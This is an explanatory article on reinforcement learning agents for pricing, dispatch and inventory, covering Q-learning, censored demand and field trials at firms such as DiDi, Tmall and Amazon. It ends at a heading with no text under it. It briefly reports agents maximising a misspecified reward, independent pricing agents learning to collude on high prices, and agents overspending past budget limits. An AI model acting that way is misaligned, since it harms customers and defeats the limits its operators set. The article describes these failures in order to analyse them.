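# Reinforcement learning agents in business and economic decisions, and how they fail

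## How a business decision becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior. Much of the early work concerned board games, but many firms face decisions of the same form. A retailer reprices the same goods every day, an advertiser bids in millions of auctions, and a taxi platform matches drivers to riders every few seconds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists working systems and field trials in recommendation, ad bidding, driver dispatch, stock ordering and the cooling of buildings. In most of them, a fixed rule, an optimizer or a human specialist already did the job, and an agent is worth having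 only if it does better than this existing method, called the incumbent.

### One shop, one decision a day

*Learning to Price and Stock Under Contextual and Censored Demand* (Han, Ding and Zhang, 2026) models a shop that sells a single product. Every morning, the shop sets a price and decides how many units to put on the shelf. The model has most of the parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

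The state is what the agent knows when it decides: the units left over from yesterday, plus anything that helps to predict demand, such as the day of the week. The action is a pair of numbers, the price p and the stock level y to which the shop fills the shelf. Customers then ask for D units, and the shop sells D or y, whichever is smaller. The reward is the day's profit:

profit = p × (units sold) − b × (units customers wanted but could not buy) − h × (units left over)

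Here b is the penalty for each lost sale and h is the cost of holding a unit overnight. The formula omits the wholesale price, which a real shop would also subtract. Suppose the price is 10, the shelf holds 20 units, b is 2 and h is 1. If customers want 15 units, the shop earns 150 − 5 = 145 and carries five units over to the next day. If they want 26, it earns 200 − 12 = 188 and ends the day with an empty shelf.

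The transition is the partly random rule that determines tomorrow's state from today's state and action. In this shop, tomorrow's opening stock is today's leftovers minus whatever spoils. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One line of a policy could be "on a Friday with fewer than ten units left, charge 11 and fill the shelf to 30."

The reward is only a proxy for what the owner wants. Murphy (2024) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can maximize a badly specified reward and still disappoint its user. If the formula above left out the holding cost, for example, the best policy would be to fill the shelf completely every morning.

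The last part of the problem is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent maximizes today's reward, plus γ times tomorrow's, plus γ² times the next day's, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 ten days away counts for about 35. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and considers only today's reward. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so 0.9 corresponds to an outlook of about ten steps. For a shop that decides once a day, that is about ten days, which is rather short if a price rise drives customers away over a season. Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences, while engineers, as Rawat notes, often treat it as a setting to tune.

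State, action, reward, transition and discount factor make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. If deliveries take three days, the state must include the units on the way as well as those on the shelf. If shoppers remember last week's sale, it must include last week's price.

### When a simpler method is enough

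A problem is sequential when today's action changes tomorrow's situation. The shop that Han and colleagues study barely meets this definition. Restocking is instant, so the shop can repair most mistakes the next morning, and they compare their algorithm with a myopic rule that picks the best price and stock for one day alone. For any given price, the best stock level is expected demand plus a safety stock big enough to cover the random part of demand on a fraction (b + p)/(b + p + h) of days. With the numbers above, that is 12/13, or about 92% of days. A decent demand forecast and a spreadsheet would be enough to run this shop. One day affects the next only when leftover stock exceeds the next day's ideal level, and Han and colleagues need a separate argument, based on queueing theory, to bound the cost of that excess.

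Today's decision affects later rewards much more when customers remember past offers. Rawat simulates a firm that offers each of 40 arriving consumers a discount of between 0 and 25%. Buyers judge each offer against the running average of past discounts, so a generous discount today lowers demand later. A myopic policy, which maximized the immediate margin, earned a total discounted reward of 3.61, while a policy of staying at full price earned 3.95. Both policies included the same amount of random discounting. The myopic policy earned almost 9% less because it didn't account for the later sales lost to each discount.

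A decision problem is a contextual bandit when actions affect the reward but not the next situation. Murphy gives the example of online advertising, where the web page is the context, the choice of ad is the action and a click is the reward. The ad shown to one visitor does not affect which page the next visitor opens. A bandit method therefore does not need to plan ahead, but it must still experiment because it learns only about the ads it shows.

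If the price is fixed, restocking is instant and the shop can count every customer, it needs only an ordinary demand forecast and the stock formula, with no experimenting. According to Rawat, a learning agent adds risk and no return if a one-day rule or a standard optimization method already earns nearly all the available profit.

### Learning by trial

Suppose the problem is sequential, and the shop knows neither its demand curve nor the odds of moving from one state to another. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, dispenses with both. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. At the end of each day the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

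new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far one day's experience moves an estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the table's entry for a certain price and stock level on a quiet Monday is 50. The agent earns a reward of 6 that day, and the best entry for Tuesday's state is 52. The new estimate for Monday's action is 6 + 0.9 × 52 = 52.8, which is 2.8 above the current entry. The agent adds a tenth of that difference, so the entry becomes 50.28.

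Only 6 of that 52.8 is money received; the rest is the agent's own estimate about Tuesday. Using its own estimates lets the agent link a distant payoff back, day by day, to the decision that caused it, but errors in those estimates also spread back to earlier days.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table's entries converge to the true values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, a separate entry for each state-action pair, infinitely many trials of every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. A constant rate of 0.1 violates the condition on the squares, so the entries keep fluctuating in a random environment. A constant rate may still suit a market that keeps changing.

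The requirement for endless repetition is why the agent explores, meaning it tries actions that do not currently look best so that it can learn their effects. Rawat cites a 1974 result by the economist Michael Rothschild: a seller who always charges the best-looking price can stay at a bad one forever, because sales at that price give no information about the others. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and ten possible prices, each price has at least a 1% chance of being chosen each day.

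Exploring all actions equally is also the method's weakness, because it ignores how much worse one action looks than another. In Murphy's comparison of two actions, the worse one gets a 5% chance whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. A shop that explores this way tests a ruinous price as often as a promising one. Boltzmann exploration, which weights actions by their estimated reward, gives the worse action a 45% chance in the first case and almost none in the second. Another common fix is to shrink ε over time.

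The table grows quickly as states and actions are added. Fifty stock levels and seven weekdays make 350 states, and twenty prices and fifty order sizes make 1,000 actions, so the table has 350,000 entries. At one decision a day, trying each entry once would take more than nine centuries. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that estimates values from the state. With a network, a sale at a price of 10 also changes the estimate for a price of 10.10. In 2015, one such network, the deep Q-network, learned to play 49 Atari video games from screen pixels and reached human-level play on 29 of them.

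The convergence proof no longer applies when an approximating function replaces the table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge in this case, and Rawat describes a later six-state example in which the weights grow without bound. Deep Q-learning combines three features that are safe in pairs but can together make learning diverge: an approximating function, updates that build on other estimates, and data from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about.

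### Families of algorithms, and where they train

Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, learn the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value. A related method, SARSA, updates toward the value of the action the agent will actually take next, including random experiments. In a textbook example, an agent learns to walk along a cliff. Q-learning finds the short path at the edge and sometimes falls off while exploring, while SARSA learns a safer path further in. SARSA's approach may well be more useful to a firm whose agent keeps experimenting with live customers. Value-based methods are awkward when the action can be any number, such as a price to the cent, because finding the best action requires solving a separate optimization problem at every step.

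Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy might be a bell curve over prices whose center depends on the state. The agent draws a price, adds up the reward that follows, and shifts the curve so that well-rewarded draws become more likely. For many kinds of policy this provably reaches a local optimum, but the estimates are noisy and progress can be slow. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training the policy, called the actor, together with a learned estimate of value, called the critic. They adjust the actor according to whether a day went better or worse than the critic predicted. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used method from 2017, also limits how much the policy gains from any single large update, which makes it harder for one lucky batch of days to move prices far in the wrong direction.

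An agent trains online when it gathers experience through its own actions. Despite the name, most online training takes place in a simulator, a model of the business where mistakes do no real harm but where what the agent learns is only as good as the model. Offline training uses only recorded decisions; *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the goal as learning near-optimal policies from previously collected data. These records are cheap and safe to use, but they cover only the actions chosen by the people or software making the decisions at the time. Real projects mix these approaches. The team behind a pricing agent for Tmall, the Chinese online marketplace, had no accurate simulator, so it first trained the agent on the logged decisions of pricing specialists and then ran field experiments of 15 to 30 days on live traffic. After training, a firm can freeze the policy or let it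 keep learning from customers.

### Why a shop is harder than a game

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to moving from research on simulated tasks to working systems. Several apply to the shop. The agent has only one shop to learn on and its mistakes lose real money, so it has to perform tolerably while it learns. Feedback can also be slow. In online advertising, the full reward may take months to arrive. In the simplest pricing problem, where a seller starts with almost no knowledge of demand, the revenue lost to learning grows in the worst case with the square root of the number of customers. With 10,000 customers, the loss is roughly the revenue from 100 of them. No algorithm can improve on that rate without further assumptions about demand.

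Demand also shifts with seasons, fashions and nearby roadworks, whereas Watkins and Dayan's proof assumes fixed probabilities of moving between states. When demand changes, old experience can become worse than none. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) addresses stock ordering under changing demand with an algorithm that restarts learning when it detects a change in the distribution.

Competitors raise a different difficulty because, unlike the seasons, they react to the shop's prices. A rival may cut its price because the shop did. If the rival also uses a learning agent, each agent optimizes its policy against strategies that are also changing, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (2025) describes.

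Sales records also miss any demand that exceeds stock. Suppose a shop stocks 20 units each day and customers want 15, 26 and 31 on three successive days. The till records sales of 15, 20 and 20, an average of 18.3, when true demand averaged 24. Statisticians call such data censored. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) explains that a day's sales reveal exact demand only when demand is below the stock level. On any other day, the shop learns only that demand was at least as high as its stock. How much demand stays hidden therefore depends on the shop's own past stocking, and *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) focuses on this dependence. Real records can be even less informative. *InvEvolve* (2026) used retail data without reliable daily stock counts, so it had to infer from a proxy when the shelves had run out.

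Censoring also affects the reward, because the profit formula subtracts a penalty for every lost sale and the shop cannot count lost sales. On a day when the shelf empties, the agent therefore cannot compute its reward. To deal with this, Han and colleagues' algorithm begins with a phase in which it tries random prices and stocks more than customers are likely to want. It accepts the extra holding cost so that it can observe all the demand.

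### Three failures that are not forecasting errors

A plain forecasting error is a wrong prediction of something the prediction does not affect. If the shop expects 20 customers and 26 come, counting them improves tomorrow's forecast. The failures that matter most for these agents do not correct themselves this way.

Runaway feedback is a loop in which an agent's actions change its own inputs so that its errors grow. If a shop underestimates demand at 18.3 units and stocks 18, the next sales it records can be at most 18. Collecting more data this way makes the low estimate look more certain without correcting it.

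Learned collusion occurs when separate firms' pricing agents learn to hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Rawat cites simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which independent pricing algorithms did this. Customers bear the loss, even though every agent may predict its own profit accurately.

A constraint violation occurs when an agent breaks a limit that the firm must respect, such as an advertising budget, the capacity of a warehouse or a safe temperature. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express each limit as a maximum on a quantity measured separately from the reward that the agent maximizes. If the reward leaves the limit out, better prediction does not prevent violations, because an agent that can forecast exactly what overspending will earn has more reason to overspend.

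## What deployed agents control, and how their results are measured

The damage these failures can do depends on what a firm lets its agent control, and most firms let it control rather little. Even so, the gains that firms and their researchers publish range from 0.1% to more than 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the kind of test used.

### Four grades of evidence

A simulation tests an agent in a market specified by its designers. Garcia (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for dynamic pricing and capacity allocation*, simulated a service that charges customers to skip the queue. With a pricing rule written by a person, the service earned more than it did without the option. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization increased that gain by 28% to 161%, depending on the scenario. This shows that the algorithm can solve the problem as specified, but not whether real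 customers resemble the simulated ones.

A backtest evaluates an agent on records of real decisions. These records reflect real demand, but only at the prices customers saw. One crude remedy is to count only the days when the recorded price was close to the agent's choice, though those days may differ from the rest. Rawat found financial trading agents documented only in backtests.

In a field trial, the agent makes real decisions for a limited time while a comparison group stays with the existing system. A website can randomly assign visitors to either system. This is harder for a ride-hailing platform, because riders in the two groups would compete for the same drivers. Ride-hailing platforms therefore often run a switchback experiment, in which a whole city alternates between the two systems every few hours.

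When a firm leaves an agent in charge for a long time, that is good evidence that the agent is useful, since it has to keep working through holidays, outages and shifts in demand. How useful it is is often hard to measure, because no comparison group remains once the agent runs everywhere. Employees of the firms also wrote most of the field reports discussed below, and firms have little reason to publish failed trials.

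### Why large gains shrink

Agents tend to show smaller gains in deployment than in simulation, mainly because they are compared with a better existing system. If a tuned system already captures 97% of the maximum possible profit, a perfect agent would raise profit by only about 3%. The same agent would raise profit by 67% if it replaced a simple rule that captures 60%. Simulation studies tend to use simple rules for comparison, while a large platform has spent years tuning the system it wants to replace.

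An agent also tends to do well in the simulator it trained in, because it has learned that simulator's quirks as well as its general structure. The real market shares only the general structure, and the firm usually adds rules that the simulator left out.

Gains can shrink between a small trial and a large one. Rawat describes a live test, published in 2018, on Alibaba's advertising auctions. When a bidding agent worked for ten advertisers who shared no keywords, purchases per unit of advertising cost rose by 35%. When a thousand competing advertisers used the same kind of agent, the gain was only 6.3%, because each agent's bids raised the others' costs. Adding a shared reward for the advertisers' combined purchases raised the gain to 13%.

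Rawat puts the typical documented gain against an established incumbent at one or two percent, though Meta's bidding agent gained less than 0.2%. The larger field results below come from pricing, where the agents competed with people or loose routines.

### DiDi: a price tag on every location

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, has to decide which driver gets which request. The usual method collects the open requests and free drivers every two seconds and finds the best set of pairs for that batch, for example the set with the shortest total pickup distance. This method ignores how each match affects later ones, since a driver sent to a remote suburb is too far away to pick up the next rider downtown.

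Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, kept the matcher and gave it one new piece of information. Their agent maintains a table with a value V for each location, an estimate of what a driver there will go on to earn. After each proposed match it updates the value of the driver's present location:

new V(here) = V(here) + α × [p × (fare + γ × V(destination)) + (1 − p) × γ × V(here) − V(here)]

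This is close to the Q-learning update, except that the table stores values for places and contains no actions. Here p is the probability that the trip goes ahead, which a separate model predicts because DiDi could not feed the outcome of every match back to the agent in real time. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, p is 0.8 and the fare is 10, and the table lists a value of 20 for the present location and 30 for the destination. The bracket comes to 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 18 − 20 = 13.2, so the value of the present location rises to 21.32. The agent uses a running average of recent fares in the area instead of the raw fare, so that a temporary promotion does not distort the table.

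The matcher then scores every possible pair:

score = p × [w₁ × fare + w₂ × (γ × V(destination) − V(here)) − w₃ × penalty]

The penalty covers things like a long pickup. The system rescales each of the three terms to lie between 0 and 1, and then a standard algorithm picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. If two trips have the same fare, the one that ends in a busy district now scores higher. The agent affects the assignment only through the middle term, whose weight grows during the day as the table fills with experience. In the largest city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 in the morning to 0.008 at night.

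The team first tested the agent in a simulator built from DiDi's records, then ran a two-week switchback trial in five cities, changing systems every three hours.

| City (population) | Calls in the trial | Driver income, simulated | Driver income, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (high) | 4.46 million | +4.28% | +1.977% |
| II (high) | 6.08 million | +1.36% | +1.255% |
| III (medium) | not in the trial | +4.20% | |
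| IV (medium) | 1.04 million | | +0.279% |
| V (low) | 0.47 million | | −0.739% |
| VI (low) | 0.19 million | | +0.145% |

On average across the five cities, weighted by calls, driver income rose by 1.342%, the share of requests that ended in a completed trip by 0.422%, and the share that drivers accepted by 0.296%. The two largest cities supplied 86% of the calls, so the average mostly describes them. City V did worse on all three measures, and in City VI the completion rate fell by 1.1% while income barely changed. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that looking ahead gains little in a small city with few drivers and requests. They give no margins of error, so the small-city results may be partly noise.

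City I lost more than half of its simulated gain, while City II kept nearly all of its own. Unlike the simulated version, the live one lacked a component that rejected matches likely to end in cancellation. It also had to work within business rules that DiDi had tuned for the incumbent.

A switchback can also understate the gain. If the agent spends three hours moving drivers toward good locations, those drivers are still well placed when the old method takes over, and the trips that follow count toward the old method's results. In late December 2021 DiDi made the agent its main dispatcher in one large city outside China, and the team estimated the effect by comparing that city with a weighted mix of others still using the old method. The estimate was 5.3%, but it is less reliable than the 1.342% because it used an undisclosed blend of metrics and covered a short period that included the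 holidays.

Lyft has since adopted the idea too. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* describes how Lyft added a live estimate of drivers' future earnings to its matcher and tested it in weeks of switchback experiments in most of its markets. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, dates the launch to 2021 and puts the added revenue at more than $30 million a year.

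### Tmall: choosing a reward that responds to price

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave an agent more direct control in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. From July 2018, it set the daily prices of thousands of products on Tmall, each within that product's past price range. The state covered the product's price, sales, visitors, and competition from similar products.

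Revenue was a poor reward because a product's daily revenue depends heavily on how many people open its page, and the site's traffic swings widely for reasons unrelated to price. An agent rewarded with revenue would get credit for a busy day. The team therefore divided revenue by the number of unique visitors. This worked for luxury goods. Over 90 days, the correlation between price level and revenue per visitor was −0.57, so lower prices tended to go with more revenue per visitor.

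For fast-moving goods, such as everyday groceries, the correlation was only 0.15. Revenue per visitor drifted on its own, and training might not have converged. Liu and colleagues changed the reward to the difference between current and earlier revenue per visitor. If revenue per visitor was 2.00 yesterday and 2.10 today, the reward is 0.10. In a backtest on more than 40,000 products, agents trained on this reward did better and were steadier.

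Over a long horizon, rewarding the change rather than the level doesn't alter the goal, even though the agent now earns nothing for staying at a high level. If the comparison is with the day before, the discounted sum of all future changes equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of future levels, minus yesterday's level, which is already fixed. The two rewards therefore rank policies in the same order. Subtracting yesterday's figure improves the signal because it removes most of the drifting level that has nothing to do with today's price.

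A low price may bring more people to the page, but the agent gets no credit for them under either reward, because both are calculated per visitor.

Before going live, the agent trained on pricing specialists' logged decisions, using 90 days of logs for luxuries and 30 days for fast-moving goods. It therefore started close to human practice, and it learned from the rewards that followed each recorded price.

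Liu and colleagues report that they could not run an ordinary randomized test because it was illegal to show different customers different prices for the same product at the same time. Instead, they compared groups of products that the agent priced with control groups that managers priced by hand, matched on brand, category and sales behavior. To check the matching, they had the same policy price both groups of fast-moving goods for 30 days and measured how revenue per visitor had changed since the year before. The two groups averaged 1.00 and 0.99 on a common scale.

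In the first trial, the agent chose markdowns of 10% to 90% for 500 luxury products, mostly handbags and clothes, with about ten items of each in stock. Managers priced 2,000 similar products. The two groups performed alike for 15 days at normal prices before the sale. During the 15-day sale, revenue per visitor averaged 0.22 in the agent's group and 0.16 in the managers' group, on a scale where the managers' first sale day is 1. Profit per visitor was 0.16 in the agent's group and −0.04 in the managers' group, on a similar scale. The managers had raised sales by pricing below cost. The agent also did this on one day, the 26th of the trial, but later earned back more than it lost.

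The second trial covered 1,000 fast-moving products and 3,000 matched ones. The year-on-year change in revenue per visitor was 5.10 times as large in the agent's group as in the managers'. This ratio compares changes in revenue per visitor, not its level. If revenue per visitor rose by one cent in the managers' group, it rose by about five cents in the agent's. The published figures do not include the actual size of either change. The managers were also easy to outperform, because they typically set a price at the start of the month and revisited only products whose revenue disappointed them. In a further 30 days, the team split the agent's products at random between two algorithms, one choosing among 100 price bands and the other choosing an exact price. The second did better, at 6.07 against 5.03.

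Another test on Tmall the same year used a simpler method and had a cleaner comparison. *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) picked 40 of 390 slow-selling products at random and priced them with an algorithm that groups similar products and fits a standard demand curve. Revenue per customer grew faster in the test group than in the control group on 26 of 30 days. Liu and colleagues' agent was weak on slow sellers because it learned about each product separately and had little data on those that rarely sold. Both Tmall tests were field trials, but an ordering agent, DeepStock, later took over a whole operation there.

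### Shanghai hotels: one number a manager can check

The smallest and earliest of the three trials was a pilot that ran from March to June 2015 in five budget hotels in Shanghai, drawn at random from ten candidates. Rawat recounts a study of it by Chen and colleagues (2023). The hotels belonged to China Lodging Group, a chain of about two thousand hotels. A hotel sells the same night's rooms at different discounts through several channels, such as direct booking, membership and travel agencies, and has to decide how many rooms to release to each as the date approaches. The chain had found formal models of demand and cancellations impractical, partly because managers would not act on an allocation they could not explain.

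The agent sets only the average discount. It divides the 90 days before a stay into ten periods with roughly equal numbers of bookings. Because about 70% of reservations arrive within three days of the stay, the last periods are very short. In each period, the agent chooses a discount of 10%, 20% or 30% based on the average revenue per room sold so far, rounded to one of 11 levels. A table with 330 entries, one for each combination of period, revenue level and discount, is small enough for a manager to read the policy from it.

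Learning is simpler than in Q-learning. Each entry is the average revenue the hotel actually collected after choosing that discount in that situation, so errors in one estimate cannot spread to another. The agent explores one time in ten, moving at most one step from the discount that looks best.

An ordinary optimizer converts the agent's recommended average discount into a number of rooms for each booking channel. Suppose 40 rooms remain, direct bookers get 10% off, agencies get 30% off, and the agent recommends an average of 20%. A hotel that prefers agencies can release at most 20 rooms to them. The hotel still decides which channel it prefers.

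Here too, law or industry custom ruled out charging guests different prices at random. The researchers compared each pilot hotel with a weighted blend of 271 other hotels in the city. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% on average, and the chance of a result that large without a real effect was below 1%. The average room rate rose by 5.9% and occupancy by 5.2%, though neither increase was statistically significant on its own. One hotel gained 20.8%, mostly from higher occupancy. Five hotels over one spring provide little evidence of what the gain would be across two thousand, but the chain adopted the system after the trial.

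### A narrow lever, dense logs and a fallback

DiDi's agent supplies one term of a score, and the hotel agent supplies one of three discounts. An existing optimizer handles the rest. If DiDi's table is wrong, drivers may end up in poor districts, but the matcher still cannot send one driver to two riders. Limiting what the agent controls also makes the trial easier to interpret, because everything else stays the same. Rawat reviews other systems with the same arrangement. Meta's agent adjusts a couple of dozen parameters of an existing bidding rule, and the cooling agent BCOOLER returns control to the building's old controller when it finds no safe action. Tmall's agent had more control than DiDi's or the hotel's, and its past price range was the main limit on the damage it could do.

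The second condition is many recorded decisions whose results arrive quickly. DiDi's trial produced over 12 million calls in two weeks. The hotels had far fewer bookings, which is one reason the small table suited them.

Dispatch systems documented in 2025 and 2026 mostly use this design. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, posted in July 2025, describes a system that includes a location value in the matching score in more than 400 cities. A neural network replaces the table and learns from idle time as well as trips, so it assigns lower values to destinations where drivers tend to wait. Uber retrains the network weekly and compares its estimates with what drivers later earned. If the estimates get worse, the matcher automatically uses them less often. In switchback experiments, driver earnings rose 0.52% and rider cancellations fell 2.2%.

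The agent at DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, has even narrower control. An optimizer assigns couriers to orders, and one of its weights sets how much fast delivery matters compared with batching, where one courier carries several orders. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026), the agent multiplies that weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 for each store every 20 seconds. Multiplying by 1.0 gives the same weight as the existing system.

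DoorDash had plenty of records, but they were collected with a fixed weight and so contained no evidence about what other weights would do. The firm first had to create that evidence by choosing multipliers at random in 0.5% of its regions for about two days, then repeating the exercise with a half-trained policy. Wu and colleagues then ran a two-week switchback trial over about 4,000 regions. The share of batched orders rose by 0.5 percentage points, from 47.5%. Couriers spent 1.3 seconds less on each delivery, out of about 19 minutes, and 0.9 seconds less waiting at the restaurant. Delivery time for customers did not change significantly. Detecting effects this small requires a very large trial, and they would be worth the engineering only to a very large firm.

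DiDi's newer agents in Brazil decide which possible matches to hold back in the hope of a better one. In *EXHOLD*, Liu, Wan and Lu (2026) use a contextual bandit to sort each driver–order pair into a tier. A separate optimizer assigns a waiting time to each tier, subject to a limit on how often the system delays trips that would have gone ahead anyway. Holding a match affects later matches, so the problem is sequential, but the team chose a simpler learner that engineers can monitor and roll back quickly.

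Two months later, *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made the reward much more complicated, though the agent still only chooses a tier. EXHOLD's designers had set the penalties for different kinds of cancellation by hand, whereas the new system learns its reward by comparing matches that ended in a completed trip with related ones that did not. In a 28-day randomized trial covering about 100,000 requests a day, it raised completed trips and driver income and cut cancellations relative to EXHOLD. DiDi then launched it across Brazil.

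*GenMatch* (2026) fits the pattern least well. Its model can either supply predictions to a conventional ride-hailing matcher or generate the matches itself. In an online trial, generating the matches raised the completion rate by 1.93% and the value of rides by 1.48% compared with supplying predictions. The model learned from completed rides, not by trial and error, and the trial was not a lasting deployment. Still, these differences are as large as many of the gains in this section, so a firm that limits a model to a narrow part of a decision may forgo about as much as it gains from using the model.

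## Inventory agents and the errors they make

An agent that orders stock usually has more control than a dispatch agent, because its output is the purchase order itself. Its results also take longer to appear. The shop in the first section could refill its shelf overnight, but most retailers have a lead time of days or weeks between placing an order and receiving it.

The state has to include every order in transit, with its arrival date. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much ties up money in stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers would delay a purchase when a product was out of stock. Most of these sales are therefore lost rather than delayed, which makes the best ordering rule much harder to find.

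### The base-stock rule

The classic rule sets a target for total inventory, counting both stock on hand and orders in transit, and orders enough to reach it:

order = max(target − total inventory, 0)

The target has to cover demand until today's order has arrived and had a day to sell. With a lead time of three days, that is four days of demand, counting today. Suppose daily demand averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 5, and is independent from day to day. Demand over four days then averages 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10.

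As with the shop in the first section, a cost ratio determines the safety stock. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, also subtract the wholesale cost from the price. If the price is 10, the wholesale cost 6 and the penalty for a lost sale 2, each missing unit costs 10 − 6 + 2 = 6. If holding a leftover unit costs 1, the target stock should cover demand in 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, of cases. For a bell-shaped demand curve, the target is about 91 units. A shop with 25 units on hand, 20 arriving tomorrow and 20 the day after has 65 in total, so it orders 26. With 95 in total, it would order nothing.

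A rule of this form is optimal in the standard model when customers wait for missing goods. If they leave instead, the rule tends to order too much, because it counts sales missed during the lead time as demand that the new stock must still serve. It also doesn't account for when stock will arrive. A shop with 65 units on the shelf places the same order as a shop with an empty shelf and 65 units due in two days, although the second shop will lose two days of customers and need less stock to serve the rest.

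A learning agent can take timing into account. Maggiar and colleagues simulated 100,000 products with steady demand and lost sales. Their agent earned 0.8% more than the base-stock rule when the lead time was two periods and 5.7% more when it was seven. The rule used the true demand distribution, while the agent had only the last 32 periods of demand. With real grocery sales and instant delivery, the agent's advantage over a neural forecast combined with the base-stock rule was only about 0.6% over 85 weeks.

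### Why general-purpose methods disappointed

*AI in Inventory Management* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical results of deep reinforcement learning in this field as mixed. One reason is that engineers must choose many settings before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the network. *Deep reinforcement learning for inventory control* (Boute and colleagues, 2022) had already warned that the effort of tuning these settings might keep firms from using the method.

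*Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) revisits six small textbook problems whose lowest possible cost is known. An earlier team had applied a standard actor-critic method to each problem, tried 250 combinations of settings and kept the best, but its costs were still 3.0% to 6.7% above the minimum. A retailer can rarely train an agent that many times. At Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns Tmall, a single training run takes about 24 hours.

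The orders were also hard to interpret. If a network outputs "26", a manager has no target or forecast to check it against. Maggiar and colleagues expect business partners to distrust an agent that breaks simple rules, such as the rule to buy less when stock is high.

Agents trained on raw sales also inherit the problem of censored demand, which online retailers can partly correct. Madeka and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, used page views:

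corrected demand = recorded sales + conversion rate × views while out of stock

If 5% of visitors normally buy and 200 people open the page while the product is unavailable, the correction adds 10 units. This is accurate only if those 200 people would have been as likely to buy as other visitors. Alibaba instead extrapolates from the time at which the stock ran out. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day field experiment with a concurrent comparison group at the Chinese retailer JD.com, but omits the stockout rate because it could not be evaluated accurately.

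Simulators also introduce errors. Many use a fixed lead time, but real deliveries can arrive late, in parts or not in full. An agent trained on punctual deliveries is not rewarded for keeping spare stock against delays. To address this, Amazon used data in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) to model how the units in an order arrive over time, and trained the agent in a simulator that includes this pattern.

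### Amazon: differentiating through a simulator

Madeka and colleagues avoided much of the trial and error by using two features of the ordering problem. First, a retailer's orders have little effect on customer demand, competitors' prices or delivery times, so a simulator can replay a product's history and calculate what a different series of orders would have earned. Second, stock follows a known rule, with tomorrow's stock equal to today's minus sales plus arrivals. Profit over the whole history is therefore a formula containing the network's weights, and standard software can calculate how a small change in each weight would change that profit.

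Suppose the shop orders one more unit on Monday, at a cost of 6. The extra unit brings in 10 on Friday if the shop would otherwise have run out that day, and nothing if the shop never runs out. The simulator computes the resulting change in profit directly for every recorded history, and training shifts the weights in the direction that raises average profit. An ordinary policy-gradient agent instead has to order random amounts and infer from noisy totals which orders helped. Alvo and colleagues applied the direct method to the six textbook problems. In each of 12 combinations of settings, the method's costs were too close to the minimum for them to measure a difference.

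Madeka and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the replayed profit can differ from the true average. If products are independent, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of products, so quadrupling the number of products halves the error. Errors in the reconstructed demand add a separate term that does not shrink with more products. A retailer with millions of products can therefore still train a badly biased agent if it underestimates unmet demand.

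In a backtest on 19 weeks of data, the agent earned 79% of what a buyer who knew the future would have. A base-stock rule earned 65%, and a hand-adjusted version earned 74%. A cruder method, which changes the weights at random and keeps what works, reached 78% in the same simulator, so most of the gain did not require calculating derivatives. In the simulator, suppliers delivered every order in full and there were no limits on order size. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences from reality could cancel out the measured differences between policies. For example, a policy that always buys more might do better in practice because its spare stock covers short deliveries.

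The field trial is therefore more informative. For 26 weeks, Amazon randomly split 10,000 products between the agent and its existing system, which used a base-stock calculation. The agent's products had 12% less inventory (plus or minus 6 percentage points), with no statistically significant difference in revenue. Both groups went through the same seasons and promotions. However, the published result doesn't include a margin of error for revenue, so it does not rule out a small loss. Splitting by product can also hide a loss, because a shopper who finds one of the agent's products out of stock may buy a similar one from the other group.

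### DeepStock: learning the target instead of the order

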